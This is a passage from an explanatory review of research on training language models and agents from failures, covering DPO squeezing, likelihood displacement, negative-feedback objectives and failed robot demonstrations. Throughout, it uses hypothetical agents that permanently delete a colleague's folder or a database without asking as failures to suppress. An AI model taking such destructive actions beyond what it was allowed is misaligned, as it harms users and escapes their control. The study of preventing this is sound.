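pᵢ + p > p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …,

where p is the probability of the penalized output and the right side includes every output. In the example, the right side is 0.46. A passes with 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, while C fails with 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. If the model strongly favors one output, the right side is larger. If the penalized output is rare, the left side is smaller.

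Penalizing a rare output can therefore do a lot of damage for little benefit. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, and the developer penalizes C with a gradient step of size 1 that lowers its log-probability. The new probabilities are about 0.73, 0.26 and 0.002. A has gained more than 0.07, nearly all of it from B, while C has lost less than 0.01. The same step with the unlikelihood loss would change almost nothing, because the gradient of that loss shrinks as the penalized output becomes rare.

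This matters for a developer who uses failures from another company's agent. The developer's own model may already assign those exact outputs a very low probability, and squeezing is worst in that case. A model's own failures are usually more probable under it, which Ren and Sutherland suggest is one reason why training on a model's own responses works better.

Ren and Sutherland also looked for squeezing in real language models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response. Almost all of these became less likely, including both the preferred and rejected responses. The exception was the text formed by taking the model's most likely token at each position, given the preferred response up to that point. Its average log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data.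 These tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and they think the growing concentration of probability on them may explain why models sometimes start repeating phrases.

More encouragingly, rewordings of the rejected responses in the experiment lost probability faster than rewordings of the preferred ones, although neither had appeared in training. The three-output example can't reproduce this because it gives each output an independent score, whereas a neural network computes all its scores from the same parameters. Penalizing B in a real model could therefore also lower the score of its paraphrase A. Whether A ends up more or less likely depends on which effect is stronger.

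### When the preferred answer loses too

In DPO, the preferred response can become less likely even when training works as designed. If its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while that of the rejected response falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the ratio between them rises from 2.5 to 20, which lowers the DPO loss. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

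"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" reports catastrophic cases, in which training made a word with the opposite meaning to the preferred one more likely, even on the simple task of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement in one word. Each model was trained on a single statement, with one preferred and one rejected word. When OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

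A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, and each token has its own list. The model scores a token by taking the inner product of the two lists, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden state in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning.

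Suppose each word has just two numbers, one for how negative it is and one for how ordinary it is. "No" might be (1, 1), "Never" (1, −1) and "Yes" (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, 2). This difference raises the scores of ordinary words whether or not they are negative, so the score of "Yes" rises as much as that of "No".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how much displacement a pair will cause. Let S⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden states over the preferred response, and S⁻ the same sum over the rejected one. Their *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score is the inner product of S⁺ and S⁻ minus the inner product of S⁺ with itself. Pairs with higher scores caused the preferred responses to lose more probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this loss.

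In their main experiment, the researchers tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and the researchers marked refusals as preferred over other responses. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a separate reward model chose between them. After DPO, the models refused the training requests less often, and refusals of new requests fell by similar amounts.

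| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the training penalized acceptable behavior, and the experiment doesn't show that penalizing real failures would have made the models less safe. It still shows that a developer who trains a model to refuse more often can end up with one that refuses far less often, without seeing anything wrong in the training loss.

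When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

These results do not necessarily count against near misses, which were especially useful to the earlier learners. A near miss should cause trouble mainly when the model's hidden states barely distinguish the forbidden output from the permitted one, and pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower CHES scores than pairs in which both answers were of the same type.

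### Learning from negative feedback alone

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derive a way to train on failures without any preferred responses. The ideal result would be the reference model with its failures removed. Let F(y) be the chance that output y is a failure, and let f be the share of the reference model's outputs that are failures. The ideal model then gives y the probability

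q(y) = π_ref(y) × (1 − F(y)) / (1 − f).

To imitate q, the new model π should maximize the sum of q(y) ln π(y) over all outputs. Multiplying out the bracket splits this into two sums:

(1 − f) Σ q(y) ln π(y) = Σ π_ref(y) ln π(y) − Σ π_ref(y) F(y) ln π(y).

The first sum on the right rewards the new model for imitating everything the reference model does. Apart from a constant, it equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), where KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the reference model. The second sum is f times the average of ln π(y) over the failures. Dividing everything by f gives the objective:

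maximize −(average of ln π over failures) − β × KL(π_ref ‖ π), with β = 1/f.

Only the failures need labels. In practice, Abdolmaleki and colleagues set β by hand.

PU learning uses the same subtraction, but with the log in place of the reference model. The reference model supplies unlabeled behavior, so this isn't strictly learning from failures alone. The derivation also assumes that the failures are a fair sample of the reference model's own failures, and another company's incident reports would not be.

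The KL term is needed because without it the objective is just the log-probability penalty, which keeps lowering the probability of failures without limit and doesn't specify where that probability should go. In the example with A, B and C, suppose B is the only labeled failure, so that f is 0.3 and β is about 3.3. The best solution then gives A a probability of 0.86, B zero and C 0.14. A remains six times as likely as C, whereas the plain penalty made it ten times as likely. With β = 5, the solution stays closer to the original distribution and leaves B at 0.125.

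If A is another way to delete the folder, the chance of deletion now falls from 90% to 86% instead of rising to 92%. But A itself becomes more likely, because the KL term protects every output not labeled a failure.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to stand, walk, run or handle objects. At each step the current model proposed four actions, a learned scoring function ranked them, and training penalized the bottom two. The robots learned to perform well from these penalties alone, but only when β was above about 1. Without the KL term, training could quickly collapse. With half the actions labeled as failures, the formula gives β = 2, the value they used in their main tests.

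They repeated this with Gemma 2B, a language model, using a reward model to rank four responses to each of 500,000 prompts. Penalizing the bottom two raised the average reward, again only with a large enough β. The reward rose faster when they also trained on the top two. Because the reward model supplied both the labels and the measure of success, these results show that penalties can move a model toward a given standard, but not that the standard was good.

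Penalties made the most striking difference in another experiment by Abdolmaleki and colleagues, in which a robot arm stacked objects. A model that imitated all the recorded attempts, good and bad, earned a reward of 24. Adding penalties for bad actions raised the reward to 77, while adding extra imitation of good actions raised it only to 26. Adding both raised it to 93. However, the penalized model was also imitating a large set of recordings, and the researchers say they built the dataset to make the effect strong.

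All these experiments had far more labels than an incident record would provide. In the tests with four samples, the labels also covered the worse half of the model's outputs, so every unlabeled sample was in the better half. But an act missing from a list of ten incidents could easily be as bad as the ones on it.

### Weakening or redirecting the penalty

To reduce squeezing, Ren and Sutherland first train the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses, then apply DPO. The rejected responses are no longer rare when the penalties begin, so squeezing should be weaker. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers were rated better than those of a normally trained model 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% of the time with Claude. This remedy is awkward for a dangerous failure because it first trains the model to produce that failure.

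Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the penalty when the rejected response is already unlikely. They multiply the rejected response's part of the DPO gap by

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−50(s − 0.1))),

where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. At s = 0.2 the penalty keeps over 99% of its strength, at s = 0.1 it keeps half, and near zero it keeps less than 1%. This brings back a useful property of the 2019 unlikelihood loss, whose push also fades as an output becomes rare.

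The table compares this method, Gate-DPO, with several others on Pythia-410M, a small language model. It shows how average log-probability changed from before preference training. IPO and Cal-DPO are earlier variants of DPO that aim for a fixed target instead of widening the gap without limit.

| Method | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses | Gap between preferred and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
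| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 | +14.45 |
| Imitate both, then DPO | −12.20 | −20.27 | +8.86 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 | +8.48 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 | +7.77 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 | +8.48 |

DPO produced the widest gap but suppressed the unrelated responses the most, and it also made the preferred responses much less likely. Ren and Sutherland's remedy protected the unrelated responses somewhat but did not protect the preferred ones. Gate-DPO protected both best, though its advantage over Cal-DPO was small.

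With Gate-DPO, the preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. However, squeezing varied in severity. In one combination, with a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary DPO lowered the preferred responses by only 0.06.

It is less clear that Gate-DPO leads to better answers. Two AI judges compared answers to 30 prompts and preferred the versions with the gate 52% to 69% of the time. With so few prompts, a result near 52% is hardly distinguishable from chance. Mouiche and Bahi leave human judgments and safety tests to future work.

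The gate is also awkward for prohibitions because it depends on the probability of an output's exact wording, which can be very different from the probability of the behavior. A response of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a total probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, but the model could have an enormous number of other ways to do the same thing. The gate would halve the penalty on that response even if the model misbehaved constantly.

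Other recent papers propose different causes of squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already finds unlikely. DPO often fails to reduce their influence enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, because errors grow fastest there under a penalty. It applies an existing technique that steers training away from regions of steep curvature, and gives a theoretical argument that this reduces squeezing.

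In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) redirect the probability instead of weakening the penalty. They study models trained on mathematics problems with rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones. Squeezing makes such a model keep returning to the same few solutions. Their method alternates the reward-and-penalty training with phases in which the model imitates a selection of its own earlier attempts that favors those to which it assigns low probability. On BRUMO, a set of olympiad problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 63.3% of problems in at least one of 128 attempts, 10 percentage points more than with the standard method.

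This doesn't transfer easily to prohibitions. The model imitates some wrong attempts, which is acceptable in mathematics because a wrong attempt does no harm and may contain useful steps. An agent trained the same way would imitate some of its own database deletions.

### Probability and meaning

Gradient analysis can predict before training which outputs will gain and lose probability, as the CHES score shows, but it doesn't account for what those outputs mean. Judging whether a penalty has made an agent safer therefore requires knowing what the outputs do. In the example with A, B and C, the penalty raises A's probability to 0.81 whatever A does. If A deletes the folder with another command, the agent has become slightly more dangerous. If A asks the user first, the agent's chance of asking first, through A or C, has risen from 70% to 89%.

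Similarity inside the network only roughly matches similarity in meaning. Ren and Sutherland measured how much training on one response changed the probabilities of others, and found that their models treated all responses written by ChatGPT as very similar, even when their content differed greatly. If a developer had ChatGPT write all the example failures, penalizing them could also make harmless text in the same style less likely, and could fail to suppress the same failures in a human's words.

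Even if a developer knows exactly how the probabilities change for one request, they can't be sure what the model will do with a different one. Two models could give the same probabilities to every output in the disk-space example, yet one might delete a colleague's folder when asked to tidy a project and the other might not. To find out, the developer has to test the models on requests that were not in the training.

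## How much wrong answers and failed demonstrations teach

Multiple-choice questions are convenient for testing whether a model learns anything general from failures, because each one comes with wrong answers. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained language models on right and wrong answers separately to measure what each kind adds.

### Two models and a ratio

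Their system, Likra, uses two copies of the same pretrained model. One copy, the *positive head*, learns to imitate correct answers, and the other, the *negative head*, learns to imitate incorrect ones. Neither copy ever receives a penalty update. To answer a new question, the system gives each option the score

ln P₊(option | question) − ln P₋(option | question),

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities under the two heads. It then picks the option with the highest score. This score is the logarithm of the *likelihood ratio* P₊/P₋.

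One question asks which substance is a compound. The options include table salt, which is correct, and salt water. Suppose the positive head gives salt water a probability of 0.3 and table salt 0.25, so on its own it would choose salt water. If the negative head gives them 0.4 and 0.1, the ratios of positive to negative probability are 0.75 and 2.5, so the system chooses table salt.

The main test was ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, with 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. In the second test, HellaSwag, the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short text.

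| Model and test | Before training | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60% | 66% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83% | 85% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 52% | 55% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73% | 73% | 91% |

Most of the gain from wrong answers came suddenly. Going from 64 wrong answers to 128 took only eight more training steps but raised Mistral's accuracy on ARC-Challenge by nearly 15 percentage points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average.

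The system hardly needed training on correct answers. When Hamdan and Yuret replaced the positive head with the original pretrained model, accuracy jumped at about the same point and still far exceeded that of a model trained only on correct answers. This is close to learning from failures alone, but the standard ARC test also puts 25 correctly answered questions in the prompt, so the system still had some permitted examples.

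### Near misses

Hamdan and Yuret also varied how plausible the wrong answers were. For the question about compounds, they could train the negative head on "salt water", on an answer to another science question ("reduce the energy requirements"), or on a HellaSwag ending ("is playing the piano"). The plausible errors helped most, but even the unrelated endings raised accuracy to about 70%, compared with 66% from correct answers alone.

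Patrick Winston's 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT showed the value of near misses. His program learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. If it was shown an arch and then a similar structure that failed to be an arch only because its two upright blocks touched, it could infer that the uprights of an arch must not touch. A random pile of blocks would have differed from the arch in too many ways for the program to identify which difference mattered.

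Likra trains its negative head to imitate a wrong answer, such as "salt water", without showing it the correct answer, "table salt", for comparison. After this training, the negative head gave plausible wrong answers to test questions a much higher probability than before and gave correct answers a lower one. The positive head made correct answers more likely but barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. So the negative head supplied the distinction between correct and plausible wrong answers that the positive head had failed to learn.

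### Knowledge that was already there

Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the wrong answers unlock knowledge the model already has, and a rough calculation supports them. If a question has four equally likely options, learning the correct answer provides 2 bits of information, while learning that one option is wrong provides log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits. The 6,615 correct answers therefore contain about 13,000 bits, while the 128 wrong ones contain about 50, which is too little to have taught the model much science.

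However, the wrong answers may have taught the negative head which wordings are common rather than the difference between true and false. A language model often favors an option because its wording is common, whatever the question. A negative head that has learned to ignore the question would still give common wordings a high probability, and dividing by that probability would correct the bias. This could explain why even endings about playing the piano helped. On HellaSwag, a negative head could also do well by recognizing machine-written text, because a language model wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones.

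If the unlocking explanation is right, a few hundred examples of failure could teach a model a prohibition that depends on a distinction it already represents, such as the one between true and false science. They would be much less effective at teaching an arbitrary company rule that appears nowhere in the model's earlier training.

The test is also easier than enforcing a prohibition. Likra only has to rank a few options, exactly one of which is correct, whereas an agent's proposed commands may all be forbidden or all be harmless. A developer would therefore need a cutoff for the score, and the experiments don't test one. Likra also can't easily write its own text, because it needs finished answers to compare. Hamdan and Yuret suggest using it to check another model's answers. An agent could use such a checker before it runs a command.

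### Penalizing only the wrong solutions

Training on failures can also improve a model that writes its own solutions. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes its successful attempts more likely and its failed ones less likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its successful attempts and another only on its failed ones. They used 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

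The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved at least once in a given number of attempts. AIME is a harder competition, and PPO is a standard method that uses both rewards and penalties.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 16 attempts | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
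| Penalties only | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Penalties, plus rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, penalties alone produced 12.5 of the 13.4 points that PPO gained on the first attempt. They also preserved the variety of the model's solutions, so its success rate kept rising with more attempts. The model trained only on rewards kept returning to the solutions it had already found, and with 256 attempts it did worse than the untrained model. The AIME results are noisier because the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

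These penalties worked under favorable conditions. The model could already solve 97% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts, so when a wrong solution became less likely, probability could shift to correct ones. The model had also generated the failures itself, which reduces the squeezing that occurs when training penalizes rare outputs. Even so, Zhu and colleagues saw performance decline after hundreds of updates with penalties alone. Adding rewards at a tenth of the penalties' weight prevented the decline.

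Training also produced far more failures than a developer with ten incident reports would have. Each round drew eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems, all from the current model and all checked automatically. If a third of them failed, that would be about 2,700 new failures per round.

Compliance with a prohibition should also be measured on the first attempt, rather than by success in one of many. A mathematician loses little by discarding 255 wrong proofs before finding a correct one, but an agent that deletes a database has done harm even if its next attempt is correct. The model trained on penalties alone still failed on 24% of its first attempts.

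### Making the errors more plausible

If near misses teach more, a developer might try to produce them deliberately. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write mathematical solutions that look right but end in a wrong answer. They rewarded the model for wrong answers only if it followed the required format and a separate reward model rated its reasoning as convincing.

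They then used DPO to further train models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The preferred response in each pair was one of the model's own correct solutions, and the rejected response was either an ordinary wrong solution or a manufactured one. The table gives the mean score over seven math and science tests.

| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Then DPO with ordinary errors | Then DPO with plausible errors |
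|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Extra training on plausible errors improved all three models, but only by 0.3 to 0.6 points, and extra training on ordinary errors made every model worse. These figures use means calculated from the paper's individual scores. The paper's printed averages are lower because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight. Neither set of averages matches the 2.03% improvement that the paper's introduction reports for the 7-billion-parameter model.

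Di and colleagues saw a bigger effect when they stopped requiring the manufactured solutions to be wrong. They applied DPO directly to the original 7-billion-parameter model, and its mean score on five mathematics tests fell from 33.3 to 27.0. When the rejected solutions really were wrong, the score rose to 34.5. A convincing solution that happens to be correct is a permitted example with the wrong label, and penalizing enough of these lowered the score far more than penalizing real near misses raised it. Anyone who manufactures near misses for a prohibition therefore needs a reliable way to check that they are forbidden. Mathematics has answer keys for this, but many prohibitions depend on human judgment.

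### Why imitating wrong solutions can help

Training a model to imitate wrong solutions often improves it, though one would expect the opposite. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate 19,000 long solutions that all ended in wrong answers. It scored 41.7% on the 2024 AIME, while the standard instruction-tuned version of the model scored 10%. The same model trained instead on 19,000 correct solutions to the same problems scored 52.8%.

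Weak teachers can have the same effect. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 30.7% to 43.8% after it imitated wrong solutions from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) proposes two explanations for why a model can learn from solutions with wrong final answers. Such solutions usually contain many valid steps, which the model learns by imitation. Solutions written by a language model also resemble what the student model would write, which makes them easier to learn from than human solutions. On MATH, a 2-billion-parameter model scored about 23% after imitating solutions from a larger model, compared with 17% after imitating correct human ones. Rewording the human solutions with a language model improved results, as the second explanation predicts.

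Correctness still mattered a great deal when Chandra and colleagues tested models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The models solved almost none of these puzzles at first, 16% to 21% after imitating wrong solutions, and 34% to 38% after imitating correct ones. The researchers had kept only wrong solutions that followed the rules of the game, so even these showed the models how to make a legal attempt.

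In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) report the more surprising result that wrong solutions can generalize better than correct ones. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on a larger model's correct solutions to mathematics problems and another on its incorrect solutions. Both copies averaged about 53.5% on mathematics tests, but on tests of general reasoning the copy trained on incorrect solutions scored 66.2% and the other 51.4%. Incorrect solutions also led to higher general reasoning scores in the other four models they trained on mathematics.

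Many of these solutions may not have been wrong, though. Tian and colleagues had another language model classify the errors, and it labeled 2,599 of the 3,660 incorrect mathematical solutions "Evaluation System". Di and colleagues, who use the same classification, define that category as a wrong answer key or a failure to read the answer correctly. If the labels were accurate, about 71% of the supposed failures had nothing to do with the reasoning. When Tian and colleagues trained on general-knowledge questions instead, only 23% of the errors fell into this category. The advantage of incorrect solutions outside the training subject was also much smaller, about 1 to 2 points on average.

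Other experiments separate the reasoning from the answer. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), models were trained on deliberately incorrect steps followed by correct answers. On one set of questions, they gave better final answers than models trained on correct steps. On another, their final answers were about as good, but the steps they wrote were mostly wrong. The models seem to have copied the form of the reasoning without relying on its content. But in *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), a model trained for reading comprehension on reasoning with wrong answers did significantly worse than one trained on reasoning with correct answers.

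In most of these experiments, the label "wrong" describes only the last line of a solution. If 3 of a solution's 50 steps are mistaken, a model trained to imitate it also imitates 47 good steps, and penalizing the whole solution penalizes those steps too. Similarly, an agent that deleted a database probably read files, ran tests and fixed errors correctly before the deletion. A developer wouldn't want to train an agent to imitate the whole record of its actions, but penalizing the whole record could make the agent worse at its ordinary work.

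### Learning from failed demonstrations

Robotics researchers have studied this problem with *demonstrations*, which record the situation and the action at every step of a task. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a demonstrator's behavior, then trains an agent to pursue that reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) was an early attempt to use failed demonstrations too. Its method looks for a reward function that makes the agent resemble successful demonstrations and differ from failed ones. It learned faster and generalized better than a version that used only successes, especially when there were few successes.

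Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, do without labeled successes. Their method needs a small set of demonstrations marked as undesirable and a much larger unlabeled set that mixes good and bad behavior. It works in three steps:

1. For each combination of situation and action, it estimates how much more often the combination appears in the undesirable demonstrations than in the unlabeled ones. If an action takes up 4% of the steps in the first set and 2% in the second, the ratio is 2.
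2. It uses these ratios to find a reward function that is low for undesirable behavior and high for other behavior.
3. It trains the agent to imitate the unlabeled demonstrations, giving more weight to actions that lead to high reward.

The unlabeled demonstrations are essential. When Hoang and colleagues trained agents only to avoid the undesirable demonstrations, the results were inconsistent and the agents failed to learn the tasks.

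The main experiments used simulated robots that earn a return for reaching goals or pressing buttons and incur a cost for unsafe events. A demonstration counted as undesirable if its total cost exceeded 50 for the car with buttons or 25 for the others. In the results below, the unlabeled set had 400 demonstrations from a safe controller and 1,600 from an unsafe one. The last column shows what an agent could learn from safe demonstrations alone.

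| Task | Imitating all unlabeled data: cost (return) | UNIQ: cost (return) | Imitating only safe data: cost (return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, goals | 49 (27) | 27 (23) | 26 (26) |
| Car, goals | 52 (34) | 31 (28) | 24 (26) |
| Simple robot, buttons | 119 (29) | 19 (10) | 29 (16) |
| Car, buttons | 191 (21) | 66 (5) | 57 (4) |

UNIQ removed much of the unsafe behavior. On one task, its cost was even lower than that of an agent that had seen only safe demonstrations, but its return was also much lower, which suggests that it avoided some safe behavior too. On the other three tasks, its average cost stayed above the limit, and its worst runs were much worse than the average. On the first task, the average cost was 27, but the worst tenth of runs averaged 86, more than three times the limit.

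In two further tasks, robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. With only one undesirable demonstration and, as before, 2,000 unlabeled ones, UNIQ reduced the average cost to 0 for one robot and 17 for the other. The unsafe demonstrations had costs above 600.

However, a single demonstration can contain many forbidden acts. A cost above 600 suggests that the robot was speeding for hundreds of steps. The forbidden behavior was also simple and easy to see in the data, and most of the unlabeled demonstrations showed it too. An incident report about one deletion contains far less information.

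### Adding one good demonstration

The same group later developed a method for developers who also have a little expert data. In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) describe behavior by the share of time an agent spends on each combination of situation and action. Let d be these shares for the agent in training, G those for the expert and B those for the bad demonstrations. Their method, ContraDICE, minimizes

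KL(d ‖ G) − α × KL(d ‖ B),

which pulls the agent toward the expert and pushes it away from the bad demonstrations. The number α sets the strength of the push.

A push with no limit could send the agent anywhere, as the plain log-probability penalty does. Writing out the two divergences shows when this is not a problem:

(1 − α) Σ d ln d − Σ d ln G + α Σ d ln B.

The last two sums are linear in d, and the first is convex (bowl-shaped) as long as α is below 1, so training can approach the objective's single lowest value without getting stuck at a worse one. If we ignore the physical limits on d, the solution for α = 0.5 is proportional to G²/B. For example, if the expert spends 10% of the time on each of two actions, and those actions take up 20% and 5% of the bad demonstrations, the agent would do the second four times as often as the first.

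The experiments covered nine simulated tasks, including walking, hammering and opening a door, with two unlabeled datasets for each. The learner had 1 expert demonstration, 10 bad ones, and an unlabeled dataset that mixed 30 expert demonstrations with a large amount of poor or mediocre behavior. Scores run from 0 for random actions to about 100 for an expert.

| Data used | Average score |
|---|---|
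| Expert demonstration only, by imitation | 2.9 |
| Expert and unlabeled demonstrations | 78.8 |
| Expert, unlabeled and bad demonstrations | 94.1 |

The 10 bad demonstrations made the biggest difference where the method had struggled without them. On one task, moving an object with a robot hand, the score rose from 34.5 to 92.1. Two other methods with access to bad demonstrations averaged only 19.5 and 9.2, so failures in the data help only if the algorithm can use them.

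The bad demonstrations came from the same source as most of the unlabeled data. That made them a very favorable sample of failures, because the learner could use the 10 marked as bad to learn what was wrong with most of the unlabeled data, and so find the 30 hidden expert demonstrations more easily. "Bad" here also means unskilled, and the score measures skill. The experiments show that failures can help an agent learn a task, but they don't test whether it would avoid a forbidden shortcut that works well.

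### Finding the step at fault

Hoang and colleagues point out that an undesirable demonstration may contain good actions, and leave the problem of extracting them to future work. Their ratios already partly solve it, because an action that is equally common in the bad and the unlabeled demonstrations gets a ratio of 1, so the method doesn't single it out. But a ratio measures association, so the method can mistake a harmless action that tends to accompany failures for a bad one. If all recorded deletions happened in production and most ordinary work happened on test machines, the method would treat reading a production log as suspicious.

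Yang and colleagues try to judge each step directly. One of their examples asks for the sum of the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. The model correctly finds 14 of them, from 105 to 196, but adds 105 and 196 to get 299 instead of 301, which leads to a total of 2,093. Later it adds all the numbers one by one and gets the correct total, 2,107. It notices the conflict but can't find the error, and answers 2,093. Penalizing the whole solution would also discourage the model's best step, checking its work.

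To avoid this, they split each failed solution into steps and had two AI judges mark each step as correct or incorrect. The judges marked a step as incorrect if it built on an earlier mistake, and as correct if it fixed the mistake or started a new approach. Training then penalized correct steps in failed solutions half as strongly as incorrect ones.

The benefit was modest. The average score on four tests of mathematics and programming was 66.1% before training. After training on data that included about 15,000 failed solutions, it rose to 67.4% without step labels and 68.5% with them. One reason may be that the judges disagreed. One judge marked 55% of the text in the failed solutions as correct, measured by length, while the other marked 32%, and they agreed on only 22%.

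Agents add another difficulty because the fault may be something they didn't do. When the agent in the sixteen-act world permanently deletes a file without approval, the missing step is asking the user. A judge that checks each command separately could find nothing wrong. The developer can fix this by labeling the deletion together with its context, or by adding a near miss in which the agent asks first and then runs the same command.

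### Forgetting dangers that no longer occur

An agent can learn to avoid a danger and later forget it. Lipton and colleagues studied this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). Many reinforcement learning agents train on a store of their recent experience. If the store holds the last million steps, an agent that goes a million steps without an accident has no accidents left to learn from. Training continues to change the network's parameters, and its estimates for dangerous situations can drift until the agent tries one again. The agent then has an accident and relearns the lesson, and the cycle repeats.

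An agent can keep dangerous situations in a separate store that it never overwrites. A second network, the fear model, learns from this store and from a store of safe situations to predict whether a catastrophe is near. Training lowers the value of any action that leads to a situation the fear model rates as dangerous. In simple simulated environments and several Atari games, agents with a fear model had fewer catastrophes than ordinary agents.

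The fear model locates faults crudely, by treating every situation within a fixed number of steps before a catastrophe as dangerous. If that number is too small, the warning comes too late for the agent to escape. If it is too large, the agent also learns to fear harmless situations.

Language models trained only on new mistakes could have a similar weakness. In Zhu and colleagues' method, a problem produces no more updates once the model consistently solves it. They count this as an advantage because it prevents overfitting, but it also means that the model is no longer trained against mistakes it has stopped making. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a mistake that reappears in a later attempt will be penalized again. But an agent would have to delete a database before it could relearn not to, so its developer needs to keep the old failures in the training data for as long as training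 continues.

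## When a model learns the failure instead of the prohibition

A model trained on old failures may learn to produce them, even if each one has a warning attached. For example, insecure code might have a comment above it saying not to use it. A human reader would take this as a prohibition, but a language model that learns to predict the text may simply learn to write the warning and then the code.

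### Why a warning may not help

Ordinary training on text raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. For a document that consists of a warning and then some bad code, the loss is

−ln P(warning) − ln P(bad code | warning).

Training lowers this loss by making the warning more likely and by making the bad code more likely after the warning. No term in the formula lowers the probability of the bad code anywhere else. Suppose that after training, a model asked for a login page starts with the warning 90% of the time, and writes the bad code in 80% of those cases. At least 72% of its answers will contain bad code, correctly labeled as something not to use.

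The label could still be useful. If all the bad code in the training data carries a warning, the absence of a warning predicts good code. Whether the model repeats the failure or avoids it may therefore depend on who controls the label when people use the model.

### Insecure code with warnings attached

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on different data. One copy was trained on code with security flaws presented as if it were correct, and another on flawed code wrapped in warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". Other copies were trained only on descriptions of the flaws, passing references to them, or secure code. Enkhbayar then asked each copy to write ordinary programs, such as database queries and login checks, using prompts that were not in the training data.

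| Training data | Outputs with flawed code | Outputs with warning text |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 16.7% | 0% |
| Flawed code shown as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Flawed code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Descriptions of flaws, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| References in fiction and news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

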